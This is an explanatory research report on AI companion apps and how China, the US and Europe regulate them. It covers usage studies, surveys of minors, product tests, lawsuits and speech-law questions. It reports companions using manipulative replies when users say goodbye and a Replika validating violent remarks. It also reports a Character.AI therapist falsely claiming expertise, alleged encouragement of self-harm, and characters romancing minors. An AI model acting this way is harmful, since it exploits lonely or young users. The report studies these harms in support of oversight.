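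Kaffee and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and found that all of them encouraged companionship more than they limited it. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set few limits when users disclosed problems such as anxiety, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

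The judge is another AI model, Qwen-3, which rates each habit as low, medium or high. Kaffee and colleagues report no check of its ratings against human ones in the main paper. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three AI judges on the same scale and found that all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. Judges picking at random would do so 22% of the time. But the figure leaves out cases where two judges agreed and the third didn't, and three AI models may make the same mistakes. Kirk and colleagues did more to check their measure against human opinion. In a study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose steadily with the dose.

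Some of INTIMA's categories are also too broad for a law. Follow-up questions can count as attempts to prolong the conversation, but good tutors often ask them. The benchmark scores single replies, so it can't be used to detect a companion that becomes clingy after a month.

Replies to a goodbye are easier to judge, because one that begs someone to stay is fairly easy to recognise. The two researchers who classified them for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with reliability scores between 0.91 and 1 for every app. They had drawn up the categories themselves, so outside inspectors might agree less often.

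Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that receives a million goodbyes a day would send about 15,000 manipulative replies a day. A legal standard would therefore have to set an acceptable rate and require inspectors to run enough test conversations to detect a breach.

The inspector should also test the finished product, because a persona and months of stored personal details may change how the same model replies. Some test accounts should be active for weeks before the inspector tests how the companion responds to a user saying goodnight. INTIMA's prompts are public, so a provider could train its model to do well on them. An official test would need prompts that providers haven't seen.

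## How people come to have AI companions, and how the products behave

How much a role-based rule can cover depends on who usually assigns the role, because a regulator can't find an AI boyfriend in a catalogue of characters if a user created him by asking a chatbot to play the part. On dedicated companion apps, companies and the users who publish characters assign many of the roles. On general-purpose assistants, the role mostly develops through a user's conversations, and sometimes nobody seems to have chosen it.

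### Partners that nobody set out to find

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied the Reddit forum of that name, where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI partners. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each one for details such as the product, how the relationship began and any benefits or harms.

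ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems appeared in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Only 16.7% of posts described how the relationship began. In 10.2% of all posts, the relationship began unintentionally, most often while the person was using the AI for practical tasks. In another 6.5%, the person had deliberately sought companionship or support. About 35 posts, or 2.3%, described someone who had set out to find a relationship.

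One member opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about". The member began adding "please" and "thank you", then terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. The member, rather than OpenAI, gave the chatbot its role, but it would be hard to identify the message in which this happened.

These percentages count posts rather than people, and data from this forum probably make ChatGPT look more important than it is. Replika's users have their own forum, so they have less reason to post on this one. The study period also ended just after OpenAI moved users to GPT-5 from GPT-4o, a model many members were attached to. About a sixth of the discussion concerned model updates and loss, and one member had found the forum through a hostile post on a ChatGPT forum during the change.

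Members' accounts of how their relationships began may also be biased. They often stress that they are not lonely and never went looking for an AI partner, and some may be playing down a search that embarrasses them. The labels are imprecise too. Those from a second AI model agreed only moderately with the first model's labels for the same posts, so the true gap between accidental and deliberate beginnings could be smaller or larger.

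Earlier studies reviewed in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) found that people turned to AI for romance mainly because of loneliness, isolation or dissatisfaction with human relationships. This is compatible with the forum's stories, since a lonely person may open an assistant for help with a spreadsheet and then keep talking to it.

On Character.AI, another user often sets a character's role. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts and the descriptions of 1,468 popular characters and 1,000 others. It found two main uses: intimate role-play, such as with a "boyfriend", and storytelling in which the model acts more like a co-author. A regulator can find such characters through their public descriptions, but would have to decide whether a mafia boss in a love story is a virtual partner or a fictional character.

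Romance is only part of what people want from companions. In the Reddit accounts that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, friends accounted for 36% of interactions and romantic partners for 31%. Even with romantic partners, only about 30% of interactions centred on romance, and support was more common. For *Me and My Bot* (2026), Fabes used AI models to label 5,504 posts from eight companion forums. Among the 970 that focused on relationships, companionship and romance each made up about 46%. A ban on virtual partners but not virtual friends would leave many of these relationships unaffected.

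### What conversation logs show

Companies' own records avoid the bias of forums, where members choose whether to post. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations with the company's general-purpose assistant. It found that 2.9% were "affective", meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological purpose, such as seeking personal advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

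The figures for ChatGPT are similarly low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of its conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to a summary by United Nations University. OpenAI puts a looser category, "expressing", at 11% of use; this usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. Both studies used data from 2025 or earlier, so they don't capture any changes since.

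Some of the low figures result from how the researchers sorted the conversations. Anthropic first removed those in which people were creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogue, and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. An evening spent writing a romance with Claude might therefore not count. Sorting by topic can also hide the role the AI plays. If the girl in the test case asks her AI boyfriend to explain quadratic equations, a classifier could record the exchange as schoolwork, even if he calls her darling throughout.

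The Claude figures are also a poor guide to companion apps or children. Anthropic says romantic role-play is very rare on Claude because training discourages it, and only adults may use the service. But Anthropic also noticed that when users came for coaching or counselling, long conversations occasionally turned into companionship. This supports the forum members' stories with evidence that doesn't depend on their memory or candour.

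A small share of messages can still represent many people. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is more than 47 million. The number of people behind them depends on how many each person sends. If 1,000 users each send 20 messages a day, and 100 of them devote four of those messages to a companion, companionship makes up 2% of messages but involves 10% of users. If instead 20 of them talk only to a companion, the share of messages is the same, but only 2% of users are involved. This second group is smaller and probably at greater risk. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so it's impossible to tell from its percentages which situation applies.

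Surveys, which count people instead of messages, find much more emotional use. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), about 20% of American adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from chatbots.

### What surveys of minors count

Published figures for children's use of AI companions range from 8% to 72%, largely because the surveys ask about different things. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gives the highest figure. It surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. 46% saw companions mainly as tools or programs. A third used them for "social interaction and relationships", a category that includes practising conversation and role-playing as well as friendship. According to The Post Millennial, 9% used one as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious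 interactions. The answer options shown in a presentation by Robb, a co-author of the survey, don't include a family role.

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asks whether teenagers have ever used chatbots for particular purposes, without using the word "companion". It found that 12% had used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) compares the 12% with 18% in another national survey, by the Rithm Project, which asked about "personal and relational support". That phrase could include asking for help with an awkward text to a friend.

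In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, according to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC. With this wording, the same relationship can be counted many times. If one boy tells nine classmates about his AI girlfriend, all ten can truthfully answer yes.

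The newest survey is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It counts search summaries, image generators and writing assistants as AI, as well as chatbots. Among children who used any of these, 37% had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems, or about a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of that 37% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did.

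| Survey | Children asked | What a "yes" means | Share | Roles counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has used an AI companion at least once | 72% | Friend (9%), romance (8%) |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | None |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | Teenagers | The teenager or someone they know has had a romantic relationship with an AI | Nearly 20% | Romance, friend (42%) |
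| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Has used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% | None in the key findings |

The best available estimate for romance is therefore the 8% from 2025, which includes flirting and doesn't establish that anyone had a lasting relationship. None of these figures include AI parents, siblings or grandparents, so they can't be used to estimate how many children a ban like China's on virtual relatives would affect. They also don't show who chose the AI's role.

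Chinese surveys have similar problems. 辛 cites a 2025 report by the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social app, in which more than 60% of young people had a virtual companion, with an average of 1.8 AI friends each. Soul has an interest in such findings, and "AI friend" is a vague term.

Pew Research Center (2026) also found that, among parents who had heard of chatbots, 60% would not be okay with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one, while 19% would be. Nearly half also objected to casual conversation, so many parents' concerns evidently extend beyond romantic companions.

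### Tests of Replika, Character.AI and My AI

Product tests can show how a role develops within a conversation. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three products over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. They invented a vulnerable user for each product and held unscripted conversations of about half an hour. Mark wanted a girlfriend on Replika. Maya told a therapist character on Character.AI about violence in her relationship. Anna, a minor, talked to My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot.

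Replika lets users choose whether it acts as a friend, romantic partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, but only the friend role is free. In conversations with Mark, a test character who wanted a girlfriend, the free friend soon began to act as one, flirting with him and proposing dates. The testers write that this happened without an explicit request, but their report opens with an exchange in which the user asks Replika to be his girlfriend. The test is therefore better evidence that Replika accepts a romantic role in friend mode than that it starts one unprompted.

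Mark also said that he sometimes wanted to beat women. Replika had challenged dangerous opinions in early conversations, but during romantic ones it validated his feelings without objection. This is a rare hint that a role can change how a system behaves, which would strengthen the case for role-based rules. The romantic role may not be the cause, though, because Replika also became less cautious about violence over time, and the testers didn't make the same remarks to a Replika that had stayed a friend for just as long.

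The app's commercial design also encouraged attachment. Users earned points for every message, and more for longer ones. Replika prompted Mark to buy a subscription when conversations became emotionally or sexually intense.

On Character.AI, the therapist character spoke of its professional obligations and its expertise in domestic violence, and alternately claimed and denied being a real professional. A notice below the text box identified the character as an AI throughout. The character promised Maya confidentiality. Its tone did not change when she mentioned that a child was involved, and it did not suggest contacting the police or child protection services. A ban on false credentials, such as California's, would address the claims of expertise but not the poor response to a child in danger.

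My AI consistently refused to flirt with Anna, even when she persisted. When she described distress, it directed her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended these conversations abruptly. It was also pinned to the top of her chat list, as if it were one of her friends.

The testers also tried to get around the age limits, which were 18 for Replika, 16 for Character.AI and 13 for My AI. Character.AI and My AI rejected an age below the limit but then accepted the same email address with a higher one, although on Character.AI the testers had to take an extra step or clear their browser data. Replika continued to block the address. When testers hinted in conversation that they were younger than they had declared, Character.AI and My AI carried on as before. Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18, which a child could do with one tap.

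These results don't fairly rank the three products, because each had a different user with different problems. The testers also didn't repeat conversations to measure how often a response occurred. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes, which covered 200 conversations per app, is much stronger evidence of how often companions use a particular tactic.

### How far each type of rule reaches

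A role-based ban is easiest to enforce against Replika's menu of relationship roles and Character.AI's published characters. A partner like Edgar Bloom is harder to find, but the provider may not have to monitor private chats to prevent such roles. It can train the model to decline them, and an inspector can test this by opening an account as a child and asking the assistant to be her boyfriend. The refusals by Snapchat's My AI and the rarity of romantic role-play with Claude suggest that providers can substantially limit a role this way.

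Some users will still get around the training. Members of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied share custom instructions for avoiding ChatGPT's limits on emotional attachment. An inspector who asks one direct question may also miss a slow change of role.

The timing of a provider's refusal also matters. One forum member could not stop crying when an AI "husband" of ten months rejected an expression of love, which the member blamed on changes to the model. Refusing the girl in the test case on the first evening would probably disappoint her, but refusing her after ten months could hurt her badly. A provider that has to withdraw an existing companion should therefore probably warn users and help them find other support.

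Capability-based rules like California's don't depend on who assigned the role, and OpenAI can hardly call companionship an unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships" but acknowledges that people may use it that way.

Limits on memory are easier to evade than they seem. Forum members save important conversations. They also ask a companion to describe its own style, then put the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions when the companion's personality drifts. Under New York's memory ban, a teenager could similarly paste what they confided last week into a new conversation. The ban would still make it less convenient to carry on from one conversation to the next, which might be enough to discourage casual users.

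Pataranutaporn and colleagues prefer rules that target specific practices, such as deliberately creating dependence, because broad restrictions could remove benefits that members of the forum they studied describe. The forum excludes minors, so their data supports this approach more strongly for adults than for children.

### Loneliness, benefit and cause

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media mentions that AI may have displaced friends and made some of these children lonelier, and that lonely children may turn to AI more often.

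Positive findings have the same weakness. In the forum study, 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm, but people who gave up their AI partners in disgust are unlikely to write popular posts there. Anthropic found that users' language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. People often begin by describing a problem, though, so their later messages might sound calmer even if the conversation hadn't helped.

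Providers could produce better evidence by asking a random sample of new users about their loneliness and friendships, asking again after six months, and, with the users' consent, comparing the answers with their chat logs. This would show whether loneliness came before or after heavy use. It would also show how many people began with homework or spreadsheets and came to treat the assistant as a partner, and whether the user or the assistant first changed the tone. Events outside the chat could still explain both the loneliness and the heavy use, so the study would need experiments alongside it.

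## How the rules have been enforced so far

China's rules on AI companions had their largest visible effect before any regulator enforced them. Between 30 June and 15 July 2026, the companies behind three of the country's biggest assistants closed the features that let people build their own personas. In the United States, the main cases against companion companies rely on older laws about defective products, deception and professional licensing. Europe's best-known case relies on data protection law.

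### Why three Chinese assistants closed their personas

Tencent's Yuanbao closed its persona service on 30 June. On the evening of 3 July, Doubao announced that its own would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments", and Qwen announced a similar closure the next morning. Doubao gave users until 15 October to save their conversations, while Qwen's users lost access when the service ended, according to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*

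The companies closed more than companionship features. They use the word "agent" (智能体) for any customised chatbot, and Chen notes that users could set up the chatbots as named tutors or work assistants as well as companions. The Measures exclude tutors and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the companies withdrew much that they could lawfully have kept.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that companies closed access to agents as a precaution. They were mainly worried about agents with mixed uses. The rules don't cover an agent for looking things up, but that agent breaks them if it starts remembering the user's feelings and drifts into companionship as they talk. The platforms and their users had created so many agents that companies could hardly check each one.

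If an assistant had a million agents and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, reviewing them all once would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working for a year. An agent that passed could still become a user's boyfriend after the review.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the closures mainly to compliance costs and uncertainty about what the rules count as emotional interaction (National Business Daily, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, 2026). A content safety worker told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies took the features down because they had not finished the new safety assessments they needed. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thinks the companies also wanted to spend less on services that earned little.

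ByteDance, which owns Doubao, stayed in the companion business. Its closure notice directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could create new agents. A compliance researcher told Southern Metropolis Daily that this was a way to isolate risk. The separation could help regulators, because a dedicated app can have its own age checks and reviewers. But Just Security points out that Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July stated only that the platform "may" require age verification.

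The closures were hard on some adults. China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She built an agent with a clone of his voice and details of their life together, and learned four days after finishing it that Doubao would shut it down. She felt she had lost him again. The ban on virtual partners protects only minors, so it did not require Doubao to close adults' agents.

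### Removals and national campaigns

On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules. The announcement came nearly three weeks before the Measures took effect, so the removals did not enforce the ban on virtual partners for minors. They also included agents unrelated to companionship. Ma and Zhang report that MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Xingye, had removed agents that promoted sports gambling.

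The removals were part of a national campaign against misuse of AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had begun in April. The CAC reported in a notice of 2 September that the campaign's second stage had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with some 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. These totals include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons, so they can't be used to measure action against AI companions.

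Only one of the notice's seven groups of examples concerned apps with AI characters. The CAC partly masked the apps' names and listed their offence as obscene and other harmful content in the characters' cover pictures, profiles and conversations. It did not accuse them of offering minors virtual partners or relatives. It mentioned warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for companies that refused to correct the problem, but did not say which company had received which penalty.

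A separate four-month campaign to protect minors online, announced on 20 July, is closer to the new rules. The targets of its first stage include software with "bad" personas that produce suggestive or vulgar content. Its second stage includes checks on how users enter and leave minor modes and whether those modes contain addictive features, according to 彭.

Regulators have practical reasons to start with sexual content. They can identify an obscene cover picture without deciding whether a relationship is "intimate", and they were policing sexual content long before the Measures. MiniMax withdrew its earlier companion app, Glow, from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone. The role-based ban may therefore add little in the most obvious cases. It would add more in a case about a virtual boyfriend with no sexual content, but no official record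 up to early September describes one. It is unclear whether regulators penalized anyone for breaking the ban during the autumn.

### What reporters found in the apps

Newspaper reports are better evidence of compliance than the official totals. Southern Metropolis Daily tested companion apps in April and May, and when a tester mentioned middle school, one character replied that it was never too early to start dating. The newspaper's reporting led a district regulator in Hangzhou to press one app, EchoMe, to leave the app stores and make changes. EchoMe had not returned to the stores by 21 July.

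Other apps had tightened their rules by mid-July. MoMood asked users under 18 for a guardian's details and offered them only English practice or emotional guidance. Xingye also required a guardian's details for its minor mode and closed that mode between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Miaowu Xiaoshouji, another app in the original tests, had added identity checks, but on 15 July Peng still found sexually suggestive characters there, some described as 16-year-old girls.

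Beijing Daily's *"AI陪伴"新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that, as the rules took effect, many agents appeared as brothers, guardians or family members under romance tags, and some had tens of thousands of users. Whether the apps broke the ban depended on whether minors could open these characters. The number Xingye listed for complaints about harmful content was out of service when reporters called it.

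Xingye also used curiosity to sell its extras. After about ten exchanges, Beijing Daily's reporter received a notice that an agent had recorded "new secrets", which cost about 4 yuan to read. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a similar tactic, promising one more thing, kept people talking longest. A ban on virtual partners wouldn't prevent agents in other roles from using this tactic.

A month after the rules took effect, reporters tested eight companion apps for Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) and found that minors could still reach romantic personas. One pupil in her last year of junior middle school said she talked to AI characters for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and admitted she had become emotionally dependent on them.

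Most of this was a failure of age assurance, but one result concerned the relationship role the AI played. In one app's minor mode, a character from a story about a young inventor accepted the reporter's romantic approach and called the reporter "husband". The company had replaced the romances on the front page with stories about inventors and pastry-making, but had evidently not trained the characters to refuse romance.

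These tests are small, and reporters tend to choose apps where they expect to find problems. But they show that a company can change its catalogue and sign-up page within weeks without much changing how its characters behave. They don't show how many minors used romantic personas before or after July. Users of the closed services were also moving to smaller apps, some of which advertised to them, so use may have shifted between apps more than it fell overall.

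### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American ruling predates California's and New York's companion laws. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death go ahead against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The company had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway accepted that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why a language model's words should count.

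She also treated the app as a product under liability law, to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design and not ideas or expressions in the conversations. A failure to check users' ages fits this theory well, but the complaint that a character acted as a boy's girlfriend is harder to fit, because the relationship consisted mostly of what the character wrote.

The ruling has limited legal weight because judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's account is true, and one trial court's decision doesn't bind others. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused a death, and no appeal court considered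 the speech question.

The litigation probably influenced the product. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, although no court had ordered it to. The company withdrew innocent chats along with romantic ones, much as Doubao did the following summer.

### Private suits and federal action

California's SB 243 has let injured users sue since January 2026, but no court appears to have ruled on a claim under it. The law can't easily be applied to deaths before it took effect, including those that persuaded legislators to pass it. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) predicts extensive litigation over what counts as an injury. A parent whose child never received the three-hour reminder would have to identify a concrete harm and would struggle to prove that a reminder would have prevented it.

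In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action, according to Just Security. The agency's power to demand internal documents could still be useful, since outsiders can't see how a company tests for dependence. Mills mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC, but a complaint only asks the agency to act.

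When New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told companion companies in a letter that its safeguards were now mandatory. The state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty under it. National Law Review reports that the Texas attorney general has demanded information from AI companies he accuses of marketing chatbots as mental health aids. He did this without a dedicated companion law.

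### The states against Character.AI

Kentucky's suit shows that a state can attempt a broad case under general law. Its attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, alleging that they marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while it exposed minors to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Part of the case concerns roles, since some characters allegedly called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice.

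A newer filing in the case contains the most serious allegations. As Horwitz (2026) summarises it in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, the filing alleges that in conversations in 2025, chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards, and couldn't. That is mildly encouraging about the safeguards, but it isn't evidence about whether the allegations are true. Regulators also need stored conversations, because the product may have changed by the time a case becomes public.

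Pennsylvania has used licensing law to sue over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, as Ruttenberg describes in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*. The state can easily prove that a chatbot has no medical licence. The company's responsibility is more open to dispute, because users write many of the characters. A court may have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its model plays a psychiatrist that a user invented.

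Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking that any sale of the business address child safety and privacy. The states worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer might also acquire private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. The notice reserves the states' right to object but is neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains.

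Bankruptcy weakens most of the enforcement tools in American companion laws. It normally halts private suits against the company. States can usually continue to enforce their safety laws, but a large penalty has little effect if the company can't pay it. An order that binds whoever runs the service next would be more useful. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on Kentucky's allegations in the materials it reviewed by 7 December.

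### Why a ban on a role may restrict speech

An AI system takes on a role almost entirely through words, so an inspector has to read what an assistant wrote to decide whether it is acting as a child's boyfriend. A rule that lets the assistant explain a love poem to a child but not tell her that it loves her restricts speech based on its content. American courts usually uphold such rules only if the state proves that they serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

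This objection can rest on the rights of companies and users, even if software has none. A company can argue that it expresses itself through the characters it designs, and a user who writes a character is clearly expressing something. Other users may have a right to read the result, and Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to make that argument.

The closest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed correlation at best, and its law did not cover other violent entertainment. A ban on virtual partners for minors would have similar weaknesses, since no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the partner role and teenagers could still buy romance novels. The state could reply that AI companions, unlike novels, can recall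 what users have confided and urge them not to end a conversation.

Clauses on sexual content are safer from First Amendment challenges. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual material harmful to minors, applying intermediate scrutiny rather than the more demanding strict scrutiny. The ruling helps states restrict explicit role-play, but it may not help them restrict non-sexual messages, such as a chatbot telling a user it missed them.

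Bans on false professional titles are fairly safe from First Amendment challenges because states may punish fraud. Laws like Illinois's, which forbid providing the professional service as well as using the title, are more vulnerable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, though it let states regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. The Illinois law's survival could therefore depend on whether a chatbot's questions about someone's panic attacks count as treatment or conversation.

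Some behaviour-based rules have the same problem. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions also depend on what the chatbot writes. A duty to end the session when a user asks and limits on memory or time are easier to defend because they apply whatever the conversation is about.

Required notices raise a different issue because they force a company to say something. The trade group NetChoice is asking a federal court to strike down California's mental health warnings for social media. It argues that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for it, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A reminder that a companion is an AI should be easier to defend because it states a plain fact about the product. No court appears to have decided yet whether a companion law violates the First Amendment.

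### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws.

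The executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, and it asked that the proposed federal law leave child safety rules in place. Companion laws for minors are therefore probably less likely to be overridden than New York's 2025 law, which protects all ages, or the therapist laws that apply to adults. Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides any of them.

Companies can also narrow a law before it is passed. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If they win an exemption for general-purpose assistants, the product in the test case could fall outside a state's law, however well the state enforces it.

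### Italy's case against Replika

In February 2023, two years before the AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of the Replika app, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and found that the app did not check users' ages. It also held that a contract could not justify Luka's use of children's data, because minors can't validly agree to one.

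That same month, Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, which the Italian order had not required. The timing suggests a connection to the order but doesn't prove one. Some adults whom the order didn't affect still found that their AI partners had changed.

In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It found that Luka had failed to identify a proper legal basis for processing personal data, given users inadequate information and lacked effective age checks. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its AI.

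The authority could make these findings by examining Replika's registration process and privacy policy, without having to prove that anyone had become dependent on the companion. Evidence of dependence would have been much harder to obtain. But correcting these failings would not change how the companion treats adult users.

No authority appears to have published a decision against an AI companion under Article 5 of the AI Act. National enforcement is new, since member states had until August 2025 to designate the responsible authorities and several missed the deadline. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that Article 5 can't work, but it leaves open how much proof of psychological harm an authority would need.

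### The approaches compared

The table compares the three types of rule on five points, using the enforcement record and, where there is none, the wording of the laws.

| | Role-based | Capability-based | Behaviour-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an authority must prove | The system acted as a partner, relative or licensed professional | The product has the listed abilities and the provider omitted a required safeguard | The system did something forbidden; under Article 5, serious harm must also be likely |
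| Who can see the evidence | Anyone, if the app publishes the character; otherwise mainly the user and provider | Anyone with a test account, for memory, notices and time limits | Testers can provoke some conduct, but only the provider can count how often it happens |
| Dependence on age assurance | Complete for China's ban; none for therapist bans that cover all ages | Low for general duties; high for limits on minors | Low for rules that protect everyone; high for those on minors |
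| Ease of evasion | Rename the role or let users create it | Hard for providers, who would have to remove useful features | Switch to a tactic that the law doesn't list |
| Lawful use withdrawn | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors without a ban, so the effect of a ban alone is unclear | Large in China, where a broad trigger led assistants to close personas for adults too | Little visible so far |

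China's Measures appear in more than one column because they combine a broad trigger for when the rules apply with a narrow ban based on role. The closures seem to have followed mainly from the trigger. Like Zhang and Xue, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, links the closures to agents' long-term memory and role settings (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

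The harms that are easiest to find evidence of aren't always the worst. Chinese regulators have punished indecent pictures, Italy has punished missing age checks, and Kentucky is comparing advertisements with what the product did. Evidence that users are slowly becoming dependent is mostly in the provider's own records. American courts can order companies to hand these over, but this usually happens after someone has been hurt. China's safety assessments reach the regulator earlier, but they have no section on the role the companion plays.

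Age assurance is a weakness of all three types when they protect only minors. Stricter checks would help, but Xue adds that providers have to keep monitoring accounts after users register. He thinks a provider should check a user's age again if the activity on an adult account looks like a child's. That would require the provider to analyse every adult's private conversations for signs that the user is a minor.

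The Chinese company UBTECH launched humanlike robots for adults in June 2026, priced from 119,800 yuan, and promoted them for emotional companionship. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots were companions but "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". No ban applies to UBTECH because it sells to adults, but a company that wanted to sell to teenagers could use the same description to evade one.

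### What is too recent to judge

Enforcement so far shows that large companies will withdraw features quickly when a rule is vague and their exposure is great, that smaller apps comply unevenly, and that authorities can use older laws against companions without waiting for new ones. It is too early to know whether any of this has made users less dependent. Finding out would require surveys with the same questions about companions' roles before and after the rules, and neither China nor California appears to have published any.

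American courts have had little to interpret because the strictest rules have not yet taken effect. New York's restrictions on chatbots for minors start in January 2027, and California's start that July. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing the two, since only New York's restrictions prohibit an AI best friend as well as an AI boyfriend.

Researchers could survey teenagers in both states to see whether those in California move from AI partners to AI friends and whether dependence falls less there than in New York. They would need to run the first survey before New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeat it a year later. The two laws also differ on memory and daily time limits, so the comparison couldn't completely isolate the effect of role.
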